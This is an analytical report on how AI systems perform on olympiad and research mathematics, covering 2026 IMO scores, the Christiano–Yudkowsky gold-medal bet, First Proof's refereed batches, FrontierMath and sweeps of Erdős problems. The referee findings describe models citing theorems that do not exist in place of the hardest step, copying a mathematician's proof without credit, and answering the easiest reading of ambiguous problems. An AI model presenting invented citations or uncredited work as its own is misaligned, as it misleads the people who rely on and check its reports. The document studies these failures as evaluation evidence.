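| | 1: Number theory | 2: Geometry | 3: Combinatorics | 4: Triangle game | 5: Algebra | 6: Number theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
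| GLM 5.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Median contestant | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Most of the weaker models lost their points on problems 2, 3 and 6, which come from three different areas. Combinatorics no longer stands out, and Kimi K3 did better on it than on geometry. Algebra was much easier for the models than for people. The median contestant got 2 points on problem 5, while all the models in the table except Qwen got 7. Price does not reliably predict which models fail. GLM 5.2's run cost $2.39, about three-quarters as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but earned half the points.

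A harness helps but does not necessarily make up for a weaker model. Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoFyn Technical Report* that every model with room to improve scored higher on the 2026 problems with their harness than with its developer's own coding agent. However, none of their 18 runs with models below the top tier solved problem 3. NVIDIA's officially marked system, which used a large search, earned only one point on each of problems 3 and 6.

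*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's system settled on all six of its proofs within 100 minutes of starting each day's session, although it had four and a half hours. The researchers let the search continue after the contest. After more than eight hours, the system produced a better proof for problem 6, which independent mathematicians gave 4 out of 7, but it made no progress on problem 3.

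Some models still accept wrong proofs as correct. The models that checked proofs for NVIDIA's system estimated its score at about 32, two points more than the official markers gave it. The whole difference came from problems 3 and 6. A separate group of models marked the proofs afterwards and made the same error, so Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot.

Hasan and colleagues use a check that depends less on a model's opinion. When a proof claims a bound, their system looks for a counterexample among small and extreme cases. On the tiling problem, this would refute the diagonal formula on a 4 × 4 grid, but it would not refute GPT-5's second guess until it tried a 9 × 9 grid. Failing to find a counterexample does not prove the bound, and Hasan and colleagues think research problems would need a proof checker such as Lean. The harness in *Humanize Olympiad Agents*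 still failed most often on research-level problems. It solved 251 of the 304 in a collection called Lean-Eval, while GPT-5.6 alone solved 112.

Olympiad scores are very little evidence of how well a model solves problems that depend on reading a picture, because the IMO states even its geometry problems in words. Models are much less reliable with images. On Chartography, a test by the data company Surge AI that uses contour maps, survival curves and other specialised charts, Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6% and GPT-6 Astra 71%. Reading a chart differs from reasoning about a geometric figure, and part of the weakness is easy to reduce. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did significantly better on the same test, at the same or lower cost, when it had tools for cropping and analysing the images. But an engineer or a radiologist works from images that nobody has described in words, and a perfect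 IMO score is no evidence that a model can do the same.

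## The bet on an olympiad gold and what its outcome was meant to show

After an AI wins a gold medal, people can make the result fit almost any view of AI. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed in November 2021 about the chances of an AI winning gold, more than three years before it happened. In February 2022, Christiano published the terms of their bet and the beliefs he would change if he lost.

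The bet grew out of a disagreement about how AI would transform the world. Yudkowsky expected life to go on much as usual until a sudden break, while Christiano expected rapid but fairly smooth change. This was hard to turn into a bet, because both would forecast the next few years by extending current trends. Yudkowsky named events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years, or developers spending $10 trillion to train a single model. But a bet on that kind of growth might not be settled until just before the end of the world. A bet on an olympiad gold was less relevant to their disagreement, but it would be settled by a set date.

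### The terms

Christiano's snap judgement was that an olympiad gold by 2025 was out of reach for AI, but he raised his estimate within the week after looking up past problems and medal cutoffs. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives the terms of the bet. Christiano put the chance that an AI system built before the contest would be able to win gold in one of the years from 2022 to 2025 at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that a system would solve the hardest problem in any of those years.

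He based the conditions on the IMO Grand Challenge, a 2019 proposal to build an AI system that could win gold. Under the draft rules in *IMO Grand Challenge*, the system receives each problem in Lean and must return a proof that Lean can check within ten minutes. It has the same time as a contestant, but unlimited computing power. It gets no partial credit and no internet access, and its developers must release it as open source before the first day.

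The organisers wanted to prevent arguments about marking. In *F2F* (Commelin, 2019), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Daniel Selsam explained on their behalf that human judges might cause controversy after the test. He also saw a weakness in the rules. If a decision procedure (a program that mechanically settles every question of a certain type) won gold with incomprehensible low-level proofs, he would probably consider that "more a quirk of the test than progress in AI".

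Yudkowsky disliked the open-source rule because it could make the prediction fail even if the ability existed. He therefore stood by his 16% probability for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". This differed from Christiano's wording, which required a system built before the contest, and they did not resolve the difference at the time.

### One bit of credit

The stake was "epistemic credit", measured in bits. One bit is a factor of two between the probabilities that two forecasters gave to what actually happened:

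bits won = log₂(winner's probability ÷ loser's probability)

| | Gold by 2025 | No gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's probability | 16% | 84% |
| Christiano's probability | 8% | 92% |
| Ratio | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano |
| Credit | 1 bit to Yudkowsky | About 1/8 of a bit to Christiano |

The payoffs are unequal because both men thought a gold unlikely, so Christiano would have deserved little credit for being right. He invited Yudkowsky to state a higher probability in advance and win more if there was a gold. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have won two bits. Yudkowsky didn't raise his probability, and Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.

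The bet was a weak test even before anyone knew the result. By Yudkowsky's own probabilities, he had a 16% chance of gaining one bit and an 84% chance of losing 0.13 bits, for an expected gain of about 0.05 bits. By Christiano's own probabilities, Christiano's expected gain was about 0.04 bits. Either would have needed at least 20 independent bets like this one to expect a gain of one bit. Christiano acknowledged that such updates are slow and wished they had more bets.

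Christiano originally wrote that someone who trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight if an AI won gold. One commenter found this far too strong and suggested a factor of 1.05, since neither man seemed to have spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote. The bet compared a few hours of thinking by each man, and people already had plenty of other evidence about both.

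### What Christiano said he would conclude

Christiano said a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A gold might also raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a very fast transition to AI far beyond human ability, from 30% to 50%. He thought a gold would show that social factors and engineering effort limit progress more than the gradual scaling of machine learning does, and would suggest that his forecasts in general were too confident.

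A gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so the implied likelihood ratio is 2. Given his overall 8% probability of a gold, this means he gave it about a 13% chance if transformative AI would arrive by 2040 and about 6% if it wouldn't. For a hard takeoff, the likelihood ratio is about 2.3. If no gold came by 2025, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 should have fallen slightly, from 25% to just under 24%.

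An update by a factor of two is modest for an event he considered so unlikely. It concerns what AI would be able to do by 2040, not how general the winning system would be. A narrow theorem prover could have caused the same update by showing that powerful methods were arriving early.

Christiano also said a gold would tell him little about deep facts about intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. He did not expect it to test whether trends predict the future well, since there was hardly any trend in olympiad performance to extend. It also would not show whether progress is smooth in crowded fields or whether valuable fields attract heavy investment, because theorem proving had attracted little investment and had little economic impact.

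A bronze or silver medal, which he roughly estimated had a 20% chance, would not change his mind at all. If AI systems won gold in only some years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, his update would be "somewhat more limited but in the same direction".

### Problems that suit machines

Commenters on the post objected that the IMO orders its problems by how hard they are for people. Problem 3 of the 2005 olympiad, for instance, was an inequality in three variables that a suitable Lean tactic could prove in one line. Christiano conceded the point. He thought there might be a 10% chance that such an inequality would be the hardest problem in one of the four years, and a 50% chance that a serious attempt would then solve it. Together these give 5%, more than the 4% he had given for all routes combined. He kept the 4% anyway and accepted that he would deserve some blame if a system succeeded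 by solving such an inequality.

Other commenters thought gold was the easier target. One, who had served on the jury of a contest considered harder than the IMO, pointed out that the IMO Jury doesn't worry about brute-calculation solutions that would take good contestants more than a few hours. A computer can do those calculations quickly. In the commenter's example, the 2015 olympiad, the five easiest problems were two geometry problems that could be solved by calculation, an easy combinatorics problem, an equation in whole numbers and a functional equation (one whose unknown is a function). A specialised program might score 35 on that paper with no prospect of solving the sixth problem, which was in combinatorics.

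Christiano mostly agreed. He was surest that the hardest problems, especially those that fit no standard type, would be very difficult for machines. Among people, solving those problems correlates with winning gold, but he recognised that the correlation was much weaker for machines and had therefore raised his probability of a gold. He later estimated that solving the types of problem he thought machines might manage would be enough for gold in 10% to 20% of years. A system with those abilities would have had a 34% to 59% chance of at least one gold in four olympiads, assuming it had existed throughout and the years were independent.

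The 2025 exam was much like the 2015 one, with five manageable problems and a very hard one in combinatorics. Epoch AI had warned of this before the contest, in a passage that a commenter on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* called "prescient". But Epoch AI and the 2022 commenters had mostly been thinking of specialised provers. General-purpose language models won the gold instead, which makes Selsam's worry about decision procedures less relevant, though they still failed on the kind of problem that Christiano had expected machines to be unable to solve.

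### How the bet ended

Users of Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, had been trading on the outcome since 2022. The market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would pay out if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI system had succeeded. Traders argued over whether a model finished in late 2024 could qualify by solving that year's problems after the contest. Christiano replied that he would now judge only by the 2025 olympiad. Yudkowsky commented on the market that he expected the two men to work out how the bet had settled and hoped they would write it up.

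*Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) noted that Christiano had set out detailed criteria by June 2025. On the Manifold page, he allowed proofs in ordinary language and accepted a company's own marking if it looked defensible. The system had to finish within the contestants' time limit, and if its developers wouldn't disclose the time, he might assume it had taken longer. The system could draft many proofs as long as it chose the final one itself, but a company could not make a hundred full attempts and report only the one that won.

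OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's systems each solved five problems completely that July, so neither needed partial credit. Christiano's criteria allowed OpenAI to arrange its own marking. His rule against picking the best of many full attempts was harder to check because the companies disclosed so little, but he had said he would give them the benefit of the doubt if they announced a result within a week. The market rose from 45% shortly before the contest to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and later resolved to yes. According to a comment under the 2022 post, Christiano confirmed the result.

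Neither system won the Grand Challenge, because neither was open source or wrote its proofs in Lean. Participants agreed on this in *gdm claims gold medal* (Thaman, 2025), a discussion on the challenge's forum. One suggested relaxing the rules, but Kevin Buzzard replied that the intent had "absolutely" been to demand proof assistants and open-source methods. Kunvar Thaman said the rules assumed that a winning system would need formal proofs, and that this assumption had turned out to be weak.

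### The hardest problem

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, thought the bet's outcome was not entirely clear-cut, because Christiano had largely been doubting that AI would solve the hardest problem. Christiano had set a rule in advance for identifying that problem. It would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. Otherwise, it would be problem 6.

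| Year | Problem 3 | Problem 6 | Hardest under the rule | Solved by AI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Combinatorics | Algebra | Problem 3 | No |
| 2025 | Number theory | Combinatorics | Problem 6 | No |
| 2026 | Combinatorics | Number theory | Problem 6 | Yes |

No AI system had reached even medal level before 2024, so in practice only 2024 and 2025 could test Christiano's prediction, and the outcome he gave a 4% chance did not occur in either year. The exception in his rule mattered in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. Even if it had solved problem 3, it might have taken too long for the solution to count.

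Christiano was therefore right about the prediction he felt more confident in, but he earned no formal credit because Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it. Even if Yudkowsky had said 16% here too, Christiano would have gained only about 0.19 bits. Machines also stopped struggling with the hardest problems soon afterwards. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) included solving the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad among its forecasts for the year, and AI systems solved it that July.

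### How far the gold should have changed anyone's mind

The 2025 medal was a gold in one year without the hardest problem, the case for which Christiano had promised a smaller update. By his own commitments, it should have raised his 2022 probability of transformative AI by 2040 to between 25% and 40%. People who quote 40% as the consequence of the medal leave out that he had promised a smaller update for this case.

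Much of the evidence had also arrived before the medal did. Mowshowitz reproduces a series of median forecasts for the first AI gold:

| Date of forecast | Median year of first gold |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 |
| July 2022 | 2029 |
| July 2023 | 2028 |
| July 2024 | 2026 |

An event given a probability of 8% carries about 3.6 bits of surprise, while one given 45%, the market's figure shortly before the contest, carries only about 1.2. Anyone who had kept up with the field should have updated their views gradually over those years. Christiano wrote before the contest that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. Neither he nor Yudkowsky seems to have published revised probabilities for transformative AI or a hard takeoff in response to the gold. Mowshowitz observed that by then many people put the probability by 2040 far above 40%, and gave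 40% to dates like 2029.

Christiano also had a reasonable explanation for his first, much lower estimate. He had competed at the IMO in 2008 and thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in his own field. Yudkowsky had picked the claim he disagreed with most, and anyone's forecasts will look worse if an opponent chooses which one to test. This excuses Christiano's quick first estimate better than his final 8%, which he gave after looking at the problems.

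The gold is even weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden transformation. One commenter in 2022 gave a gold a 30% chance, and another thought most people working in deep learning would go above 16%. Many of those people presumably did not share Yudkowsky's views on takeoff, yet they would have beaten Christiano by a wider margin than Yudkowsky did. Since people with quite different theories of AI progress made the same prediction or a bolder one, its success does little to favor his theory over theirs.

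How the gold was won is also ambiguous. Noam Brown of OpenAI credited a small team pursuing a research idea few believed in, which fits Christiano's suggestion that engineering effort and social factors would matter more than steady scaling. But AI systems went from silver to gold to full marks in three consecutive years, and forecasters had been moving their dates earlier since 2021. That looks more like the gradual progress Christiano expected than a sudden jump. A bet on the largest jump in score between consecutive olympiads would have tested the disagreement more directly than one on reaching gold by a deadline.

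## Controlled tests on unpublished research problems

Christiano and Yudkowsky fixed the terms of their bet in advance, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind ran their systems out of public view. Most announcements that an AI system has solved a research problem have the same weakness. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) repeats four complaints from a lecture by Terence Tao. Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody can work out a success rate. They often leave out the number of attempts and the cost. It is often unclear how much mathematicians guided the system, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. The paper adds that nobody systematically gives different models the same problems.

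Two projects have tried to design better tests. First Proof, run by a group of mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors have solved but not published. FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, began with problems whose answers were private and now also includes problems that nobody had solved.

### First Proof's informal start

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten statements from their own research. They had proved each one in at most five pages, and they withheld the proofs for a week while anyone could try the problems with any AI system. They set up no grading process and could not enforce their ban on human mathematical help.

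According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, language models solved at least six of the ten problems. That figure combines the best work of every entrant, so it doesn't describe any single system. Some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it could be hard to tell how much the mathematicians involved had contributed. OpenAI said its model had "limited human supervision", in which people sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked fruitful. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* objects that this was strictly against the rules.

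### The second batch

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran every system themselves. They accepted only publicly available models and harnesses, meaning code that calls such models. Each system received ten new problems and had 24 hours to return its proofs without further human input. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The team behind IMProofBench, a collection of research-level proof problems, entered ProofCouncil, a harness that mainly used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and also consulted models from Google and Anthropic. UCLA's Moonshot harness also used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

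Thirty specialists graded the 39 solutions, with at least two referees for each. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names so that the referees would not know which system had written each solution. The possible verdicts were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and rejection, and the first two counted as a pass. A proof with a gap needed only minor revisions if the referee would trust a competent specialist to fill the gap without having to check the repair. Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

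Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed: six from ProofCouncil, five each from ChatGPT and the UCLA harness, and one from Momus. The table lists these results alongside what the contributors wrote before the test about the effort each problem takes.

| Problem | Field | Human effort | Passed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computability theory | Several days | ProofCouncil, UCLA, ChatGPT |
| 2 | Discrete geometry | About four years, on and off, for a closely related theorem | ProofCouncil, UCLA, ChatGPT |
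| 3 | Discrete probability | No time given | ProofCouncil |
| 4 | Metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of working time | None |
| 5 | Random differential equations | Four to five weeks | ProofCouncil |
| 6 | Lattice theory | Four to five months | UCLA, ChatGPT |
| 7 | Combinatorial topology | Three to four hours | All four |
| 8 | Matroids and tropical geometry | No time given | None |
| 9 | Algebraic combinatorics | No time given | ProofCouncil, UCLA, ChatGPT |
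| 10 | Von Neumann algebras | Two to three weeks for a strong graduate student | None |

The time mathematicians had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of whether the systems could solve it. ChatGPT solved problem 6, which came out of months of work by two mathematicians, for $11. No system came close to solving problem 4, which had taken Larry Guth perhaps a week of full-time work. The comparison is unfair to the two mathematicians, though, because they spent part of those months discovering what they could prove, while the systems received the finished statement.

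### What the referees found

Problem 2 is the clearest example of how much a system can do with a closely related paper. Richard Schwartz had recently proved that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a smooth Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. For First Proof, he changed the kind of map the problem allows so that his theorem no longer applied but his method still could. Three systems recognised the connection and adapted his proof to the new setting. This is real mathematical work, though Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof could do it fairly quickly.

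Neither ProofCouncil nor the UCLA harness cited him. ProofCouncil's solution reused his terminology and labels, in places line by line. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a journal would have flagged a human author for plagiarism.

ProofCouncil's solution to problem 5 is better evidence of originality. The problem concerns an equation with random noise and an extra term so irregular that the usual methods fail. ProofCouncil controlled that term with the same recent technique as the contributors but applied it differently, and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees judged the proof essentially flawless. The contributors had needed some people who had the main idea and others who knew the necessary estimates, but a model trained on the literature of every field doesn't have to assemble such a team.

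Problem 3 needs no advanced mathematics to state. Several coins each land heads with probability *p*, and each coin has a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The task is to find every *p* for which the coins that land heads have a total weight of at least *p* with probability at least *p*, however many coins there are and however the weight is divided among them. Two coins of equal weight rule out *p* = 0.6, because the heads weigh at least 0.6 only if both coins land heads, which happens 36% of the time. Three coins of equal weight rule out *p* = 0.4, because at least two must land heads, which happens about 35% of the time. The same two examples rule out every value between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2.

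The hard cases are the values of *p* up to 1/3. The contributors had a proof only for *p* below 10^−46, which relied on a link with a conjecture from another area. ProofCouncil missed the link but proved the inequality for a different set of values, some of them new. It therefore passed with a partial answer, and the full question remains open. ChatGPT and the UCLA harness tried to settle the whole range, but they used two lemmas that do not appear in the sources they cited.

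ChatGPT failed on five problems, each time using a citation in place of a proof of the hardest step. On problem 4, it quoted a theorem from one of Guth's own papers that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. On problem 5, it used a result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere, an error that a non-expert would have trouble finding. On problems 8 and 10, it cited papers instead of giving the main argument. Abouzaid and colleagues saw the same pattern in the other systems, which proved routine steps in great detail and passed over the difficult ones.

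Epoch AI had credited the gold-level models of 2025 with being able to tell a finished argument from a plausible one. A year later, a leading public model still couldn't do this reliably on research-level problems. This failing also makes more work for whoever has to read the proof. Abouzaid told Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

More computation helped only sometimes. The UCLA harness cost $4,799 to run, 41 times as much as ChatGPT alone, and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil cost $3,186 and passed two that ChatGPT had failed. Errors on OpenAI's servers prevented it from returning an answer to problem 6, which the organisers thought it would plausibly have passed. Some verdicts on other problems were borderline, so Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil's score as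 "six or seven". Momus passed only one problem, but this is weak evidence about Gemini because the Princeton team found signs that timeouts had corrupted the run.

### The third batch

First Proof tested five systems on ten more problems in October 2026. The contributors' proofs could now be up to 12 pages long. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models each system used, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives the number of problems on which each system reached the pass mark.

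| System | Main models | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others from Anthropic and Google | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Used directly | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. GPT-6 Astra's run cost $36, less than a third of the cost of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's run in June, while ProofCouncil's cost $1,888. MerLean, a harness that runs GPT-6 Astra, produced passing solutions to fewer problems than the model did alone, so a harness doesn't necessarily improve a model's results.

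The organisers also changed the scoring to discourage confident but wrong proofs. Referees could now give a wrong proof a negative score, down to −1, while a system that submitted nothing got zero. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, a system with probability *p* of being right can expect 2*p* − 1 points from submitting, so it should submit nothing when *p* is below one half. Anthropic's entry, Siege, withheld five answers, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Three of the five it submitted passed. Other systems solved all five problems it skipped, but a mathematician might still rather read five proofs, three of them correct, than ten with only the same three correct.

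The AI systems credited sources better than they had in June, but still poorly. First Proof (2026) reports that the referees found adequate citations in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. The referees also gave about a third of ProofCouncil's answers negative marks for exposition.

Ten problems are too few to measure a modest improvement. A model that solves 60% of such problems would solve five or fewer out of ten 37% of the time and seven or more 38% of the time, so the rise from five to seven for OpenAI's models could easily be chance. ProofCouncil's nine is less likely to be chance, because a system with a 60% success rate would solve nine or more only about one time in 20. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches because both the problems and the scoring changed.

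### What First Proof leaves out

First Proof gives systems some of the same help that contests do. The systems received precise statements, and their developers knew that each problem had a solution no more than a few pages long. Guth and the other contributors did not know this when they started. The organisers also admit that they cannot yet test whether a system can find a good conjecture.

The choice of problems biases the scores in both directions. For the second batch, contributors first tried their problems on several models, with a limit of 30 minutes, and none of the models solved any of the ten problems the organisers kept. The screening removed two candidates that were close to published results, so the scores probably understate how often AI could prove an ordinary lemma from somebody's current work. The requirement for a short proof has the opposite effect, because it excludes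 problems that the contributors could not solve or that took them 60 pages.

ProofCouncil's developers also tested it on problems without known solutions. They collected 30 from researchers, mostly at ETH Zurich, and added three posed by Paul Erdős. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the system often kept patching the same gap without getting closer to a complete proof. Such persistence may help on a problem with an eight-page solution but may waste money on an open problem, and the system had no good way to distinguish the two cases.

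Another way to reduce selection is to draw questions at random, so that nobody chooses them for being suitable for AI. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) does this with OpenConjecture, a set of conjectures from recent papers.

### FrontierMath's private answers

FrontierMath consists of original problems whose final answers a program can check. It had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4, the hardest, and Epoch AI kept all but a dozen private. A problem in the first three tiers can take expert mathematicians hours or days, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which is a reason for caution when comparing its models with others.

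Epoch AI's summary page *AI in math* records that by October 2025 models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once, and that Epoch AI thought less than 70% were within reach. Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts, published a year later, puts the models' score at 94% by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on a revised version of Tier 4. That same month, GPT-6 Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

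Those scores are very high for problems of this difficulty, but they do not measure the ability to write a proof. Someone who answered 2,112 to the 2025 olympiad's tiling problem after spotting the pattern on small grids, without proving it, would get full credit in a test like FrontierMath but at most one point out of seven at the IMO. The faults that First Proof's referees complained about most, such as an invented theorem at the crucial step, would not affect a FrontierMath score if the final answer was right. GPT-6 Astra's seven passes out of ten at First Proof are therefore more informative than its 98%.

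### Problems that nobody had solved

In January 2026, Epoch AI started a separate collection called FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it expanded to 50 problems in July. Each comes with a program that can check a proposed solution even though nobody knows one. Hadamard matrices are a good example. These are square grids of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions, like this one of order 4:

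```
+ + + +
+ - + -
+ + - -
+ - - +
```

One of the problems is to find a grid of order 668. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but it could never try all 2^446,224 ways of filling in the signs.

Most mathematical questions are unlike those in FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* acknowledges that the collection favours problems that ask for a concrete object or an algorithm, and that AI may be especially good at those. It also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that Epoch's programs could confirm, so even a perfect system would not score 100%.

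Deciding who solved a problem has also proved difficult. In August, Epoch AI provisionally marked the order-668 problem as solved by AI after an Anthropic researcher credited three people and Claude. The day before, it had marked a problem about equations whose solutions have a particular symmetry group, called M23, as solved by humans because the team could not separate their own reasoning from the AI's. In September, Epoch AI added a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people probably wouldn't have solved without AI but that AI did not solve alone, and applied it to several problems.

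Epoch AI also changed the collection after results came in. The change log in its *FrontierMath* (2026) records the removal of five problems during the year. At least two of these already had AI solutions, and Epoch AI decided that they were not notable enough after all. One was the first problem in the collection that AI had solved, a question about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points). Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Will Brian, who contributed the problem, had expected a solution to be publishable in a standard specialist journal. Epoch AI may well be right about both problems, but it designed the collection partly as a denominator for AI successes, and removing solved problems makes any success rate hard to interpret.

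A third collection, FrontierMath Erdős, is a fixed set of problems, so it gives a success rate for each model. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems Erdős posed, chose 68 that were open in August 2026 and that he considered both important and difficult. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must produce a proof or disproof that Lean accepts. In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved two. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none.

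Further attempts with larger budgets brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five solved problems, at a cost of more than $220,000. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows that luck had little to do with the first two, since the model solved one in all six attempts and the other in all four. Repetition helped with the other three, which each took several attempts, but another 172 attempts at the remaining problems solved none.

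The Lean requirement lowers these scores. In May, an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in 18 pages of prose, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument used a deep theorem that could be cited in prose but was missing from Lean's library. A model with a $300 budget might find a proof but run out of money while formalizing it.

| | First Proof | FrontierMath Tiers 1–4 | Open Problems | FrontierMath Erdős |
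|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution known in advance | To the contributors | To the problem's authors | To nobody | To nobody |
| System must produce | A proof in prose | A final answer | An object or algorithm | A Lean proof |
| Checked by | Two or three specialists | A program | A program written for the problem | Lean |
| Main weakness | Ten short problems per batch | No proof required | Some problems may be impossible | Formalizing may exhaust the budget |

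### The same models at the olympiad

Three models have both a research result under known conditions and a score on the 2026 IMO problems from Cline's test.

| Model | 2026 IMO problems, out of 42 | Research test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 0 of 68, FrontierMath Erdős |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | 0 of 68, FrontierMath Erdős |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | 0 of 10, First Proof's third batch, in the Humanize harness |

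The first two zeros are weaker evidence than Kimi K3's, because those problems had defeated every mathematician who tried them and the models had to write their proofs in Lean. First Proof's problems had short solutions, Kimi K3's system could answer in prose, and its run cost about $2,000, many times what GPT-6 Astra's did. The referees still found major errors in every submission and thought the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Its harness may have hurt its performance, as MerLean's may have hurt GPT-6 Astra's. Even so, Kimi K3 had comfortably reached gold level and could not prove any of the ten lemmas from working mathematicians.

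Among people, each extra olympiad point is associated with slightly more research later. Three models are far too few to test for this pattern in AI systems, and the best of them already have perfect scores. A perfect score can't distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved none of Bloom's 68 problems, from a successor that solved two under the same rules.

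## Open problems solved: how often, and with what kind of argument

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had instead found published solutions unknown to Thomas Bloom, who runs the online catalogue of these problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation" and that Weil deleted it.

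The catalogue's label "open" made the mistake easy to make. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Sawhney and Sellke, 2025), it roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. At the end of that month, 685 of the 1,105 problems had this label. Experts had failed for decades to solve some of them, while hardly anyone had tried others.

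Announcements that AI has solved an open problem are like case reports in medicine. They establish that something can happen, but not how often.

### Sweeps through lists of problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its research system Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* reports the results.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
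| Answers Aletheia considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| New solutions, full or partial | 4 |

Fifty of the technically correct answers were worthless because they relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend. When the wording was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to answer the easiest reading.

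Nine of the 13 useful answers were not new. For five, Aletheia found solutions in the literature, and for the other four it apparently worked out for itself a solution that had already been published. One of those four problems, which Erdős posed in 1980, was nearly identical to a question on a 2012 selection test for China's IMO team. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered another, though the paper's authors seem not to have realised this. DeepMind's team concluded that many of the problems were open "out of obscurity rather than difficulty".

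Aletheia produced four new solutions from 700 problems, a rate of about 0.6%. *From Solvers to Research* warns against using 13 out of 700 as the success rate, because that figure combines new proofs with literature searches and relies on the catalogue's labels. DeepMind's experts thought none of the four new solutions was worth a research paper by itself, although one led to a more general result that was.

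The team also gave the 13 problems to Deep Think, a system Google had developed for olympiad problems, using the same underlying model as Aletheia. Deep Think solved eight of them with about twice the computation, so it could match most of Aletheia's results in this sweep.

In a second sweep, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus on the 353 Erdős problems that people had formalized in Lean. In this system, Gemini writes Lean proofs and can call AlphaProof. It solved nine of the problems, or 2.5%, including two questions from 1970. The researchers put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. But the system tried about 39 problems for each one it solved, so if failures cost as much as successes, each solution cost around $10,000.

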